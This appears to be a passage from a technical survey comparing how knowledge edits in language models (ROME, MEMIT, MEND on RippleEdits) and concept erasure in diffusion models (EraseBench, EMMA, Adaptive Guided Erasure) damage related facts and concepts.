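Multi-hop questions mainly reveal consequences that fail to follow from an edit. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, also looked for facts that change when they shouldn't. In one of their examples, an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has four tests of whether the consequences follow:

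- Logical generalisation: Carminowe should now have Prince as a sibling.
- Composition from the subject: a question about the professions of Prince's siblings should take Carminowe into account.
- Composition towards the subject: a question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records should do the same.
- Aliases: the edit should also apply to "Prince Roger Nelson".

Two other tests check that Prince's existing sister is still his sister and that facts such as his mother's name haven't changed.

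Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had taken effect and questions the unedited model could answer. Even so, ROME, MEMIT and MEND averaged only 38% to 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts. The methods did especially poorly on well-known subjects. In GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8% on logical generalisation for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for popular ones.

Questions about a subject's other facts give the clearest evidence of damage. GPT-2 XL answered all of these questions correctly before a ROME edit, but only 37.6% afterward, averaged over the three sets of facts. ROME still did well on CounterFact's specificity test, which would not detect this damage because its questions are about other subjects.

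As in *MQuAKE*, a method that did not change the weights did better than ROME. Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact scored more than 10 points higher in GPT-NeoX and 29 points higher in LLaMA.

Later methods improve on some of these results. On 100 edits to popular subjects, *SUIT* (2025) reports that 59.7% of the subject's other tested facts survived AlphaEdit and 22.0% survived MEMIT. AlphaEdit, MEMIT and the paper's own method all scored zero when the question described the subject instead of naming it, for example as "the founder of Paisley Park Records". The missing name could explain this, but ROME scored 37.7% on such questions in Cohen and colleagues' tests of GPT-2 XL. The set-ups clearly differ, since MEMIT scored 13.1% on aliases in *SUIT*, while no method scored below 86.8% on them in the original study.

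### Damage to related concepts in images

The closest image counterpart to CounterFact's test of neighbouring subjects is a test of related concepts after one concept is erased. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) built such a test, EraseBench, with over 100 concepts. For example, after erasing "cat" from Stable Diffusion, they prompted it for a kitten, which should also be gone, and a tiger, which should remain. They used more than ten prompts per concept and generated ten images per prompt.

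The table shows how often CLIP recognised the requested concept, in percent. Lower is better for the erased concepts and their synonyms, and higher is better for similar concepts. MACE trains small additions to the model's weights.

| Method | Erased object | Its synonyms | Similar objects | Erased artist | Similar artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 | 72.3 | 69.0 |
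| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 | 15.1 | 40.3 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 | 21.1 | 61.0 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 | 8.7 | 22.8 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 | 20.2 | 49.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 39.1 | 64.3 | 14.5 | 27.4 |

In EraseBench, UCE preserved similar concepts best but often failed to erase the target. Receler erased the most but cut recognition of similar artists to about a third of its original level. UCE erased objects far more completely in Gandikota and colleagues' own test, but that test used different objects and classifiers and a single short prompt, while EraseBench includes long, elaborate ones.

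Editing can also damage pictures without lowering recognition rates much. UCE hardly reduced how often CLIP recognised similar objects, but the pictures got worse. After UCE erased cats, a score for freedom from visible defects fell from 87.7 to 72.4 on related concepts. Eleven people who compared pairs of pictures from the original and edited models tended to prefer the original model's pictures for quality and lack of distortion.

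Amara and colleagues tried to prevent the damage by adding related concepts, such as tigers and panthers, to the list of things to preserve. This improved the pictures of those animals but didn't remove all the distortions. As the list grew, cats began to reappear.

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, chose the related concepts automatically. For each of 33 erased concepts, they took the 100 dictionary words closest to it according to CLIP and checked whether the edited model could still draw them. They also tested whether the model still drew everything else in a prompt that included an erased character. None of the seven methods they compared was best on every criterion. Their detector was right about 83% of the time on fictional characters and art styles, so small differences between methods may not mean much.

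Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, tested five methods on 206 concepts. They asked for each erased concept by name and by description, such as "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail" for a dog. Most methods did noticeably worse on descriptions, and most preserved similar concepts less well than randomly chosen ones. Most also matched or improved on the original model's Fréchet Inception Distance, so a researcher who relied on that score could conclude that the edits had done no harm.

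Wei and colleagues also found that the edited models, to varying degrees, generated more images of men and of white people than the original when the prompt specified neither gender nor race. Ordinary quality scores don't measure this effect either. *eval-unlearn* may make future results easier to compare because it runs different methods on one base model and records all their settings on a public leaderboard.

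### Where the damage spreads

*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* gives a more detailed picture of which concepts an erasure damages. The experiment used 25 concepts in five groups, such as dog breeds, vehicles and musical instruments. The researchers erased one concept at a time by mapping it to an empty prompt. They then generated 500 images of every concept and counted how often a classifier placed the right label among its top five guesses. If $G_0(c_j)$ is the original model's score for concept $c_j$ and $G_{c_e}(c_j)$ is the score after erasing $c_e$, the damage is

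$$\Delta(c_e, c_j) = G_0(c_j) - G_{c_e}(c_j)$$

Most of the damage was to concepts similar to the erased one. Erasing the English springer spaniel removed it completely and made other dog breeds harder to recognise, but had little effect on most vehicles and instruments. Erasing concept A could also harm concept B more than erasing B harmed A.

The exceptions were bell cotes (small shelters for church bells) and oboes, which the model drew worse whichever concept the researchers erased. The original model had drawn them recognisably only about 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% for most other concepts. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the exceptions were bell cotes and projectors.

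This pattern partly supports the reputation of image edits, since most unrelated pictures were unaffected. It also shows why tests with unrelated prompts make edits look cleaner than they are. These tests mostly sample prompts where edits do little damage, and they may leave out concepts that the model could barely draw before the edit.

The paper uses the same pattern to choose better substitutes for erased concepts. A synonym does little damage but leaves the concept in place, while an unrelated substitute does about as much damage as an empty prompt. The best results came from close relatives, such as mapping the English springer to the Clumber spaniel. The paper's method, Adaptive Guided Erasure, searches for such a substitute $c_t$ during training:

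$$\min_{\theta'}\; \mathbb{E}_{c_e} \max_{c_t}\Big[\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) - \epsilon_\theta(c_t)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_t) - \epsilon_\theta(c_t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the original model, $\theta'$ is the edited one and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. The inner search looks for a substitute that makes both terms large. The first term is large when the substitute differs from the erased concept, which rules out synonyms. The second is large when the edit has disturbed the substitute, usually because it is closely related to the erased concept. Training then reduces both terms, so the erased concept's name produces the substitute and the substitute keeps its original appearance. The substitute can be a weighted mixture of several concepts. In the paper's tests, the method preserved other concepts almost perfectly.

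Training on pictures can spread the damage in another way, which *Beyond Text Prompts* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes as visual entanglement. Reference pictures of a gun contain its shape and surroundings as well as the concept, so a model that learns to avoid them may also lose the ability to draw a camera. A list of words with related meanings could miss this, because a camera is not a kind of weapon.

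The usual check compares pictures with their captions on 10,000 or 30,000 prompts from MS-COCO. It is also weak here because few of those captions involve anything resembling the erased object. Li and colleagues therefore propose a separate score for concepts that share the object's shape or context. Their erasure method tries to limit the damage by combining many descriptions of the target with features at several scales from reference pictures.

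### Whether the advantage shrinks

When tests include things that resemble the target, the apparent advantage of image edits mostly disappears. ROME lowered GPT-2 XL's specificity on CounterFact by 2.7 points. In EraseBench, four of the five erasure methods lowered recognition of similar objects by 19 to 21 points. The fifth, UCE, lowered it by only 2.3 points, but it left the erased object recognisable in over 40% of images. These tasks differ, however, and erasing every cat may naturally pose more risk to images of tigers than changing one physicist's profession poses to facts about other physicists.

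Language-model edits also did poorly on stricter tests. Many edits that seemed nearly perfect failed in ordinary question answering, and RippleEdits found extensive damage to other facts about the same subject. A comparable image test would check whether a face that gains glasses otherwise stays the same. Haas and colleagues ran such a test in h-space and found that the original directions also had large side effects.

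The consequences of an edit are harder to compare. MQuAKE and RippleEdits count an edit as a failure if the other changes it requires don't follow. EraseBench, the Holistic Unlearning Benchmark and EMMA have no such test, because removing a concept seldom requires anything else to change. A test for image edits could check whether a wall darkens when the lamp lighting it is turned off. Without such a test, an image edit can score well after making only the most obvious part of the change.

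But weak tests and selected pictures can't explain all the image results. Bau and colleagues used random units as a control and scored the spire edit on thousands of images. These experiments show that small internal changes can control what a generator draws.

Language model research has good controls too, since Dai and colleagues compared their chosen neurons in BERT with random ones. But a random-unit control shows only that the chosen units cause the intended change, not that they do nothing else. Testing for other effects in the church generator would require a separate check on things that resemble trees, such as hedges or ivy on the walls.
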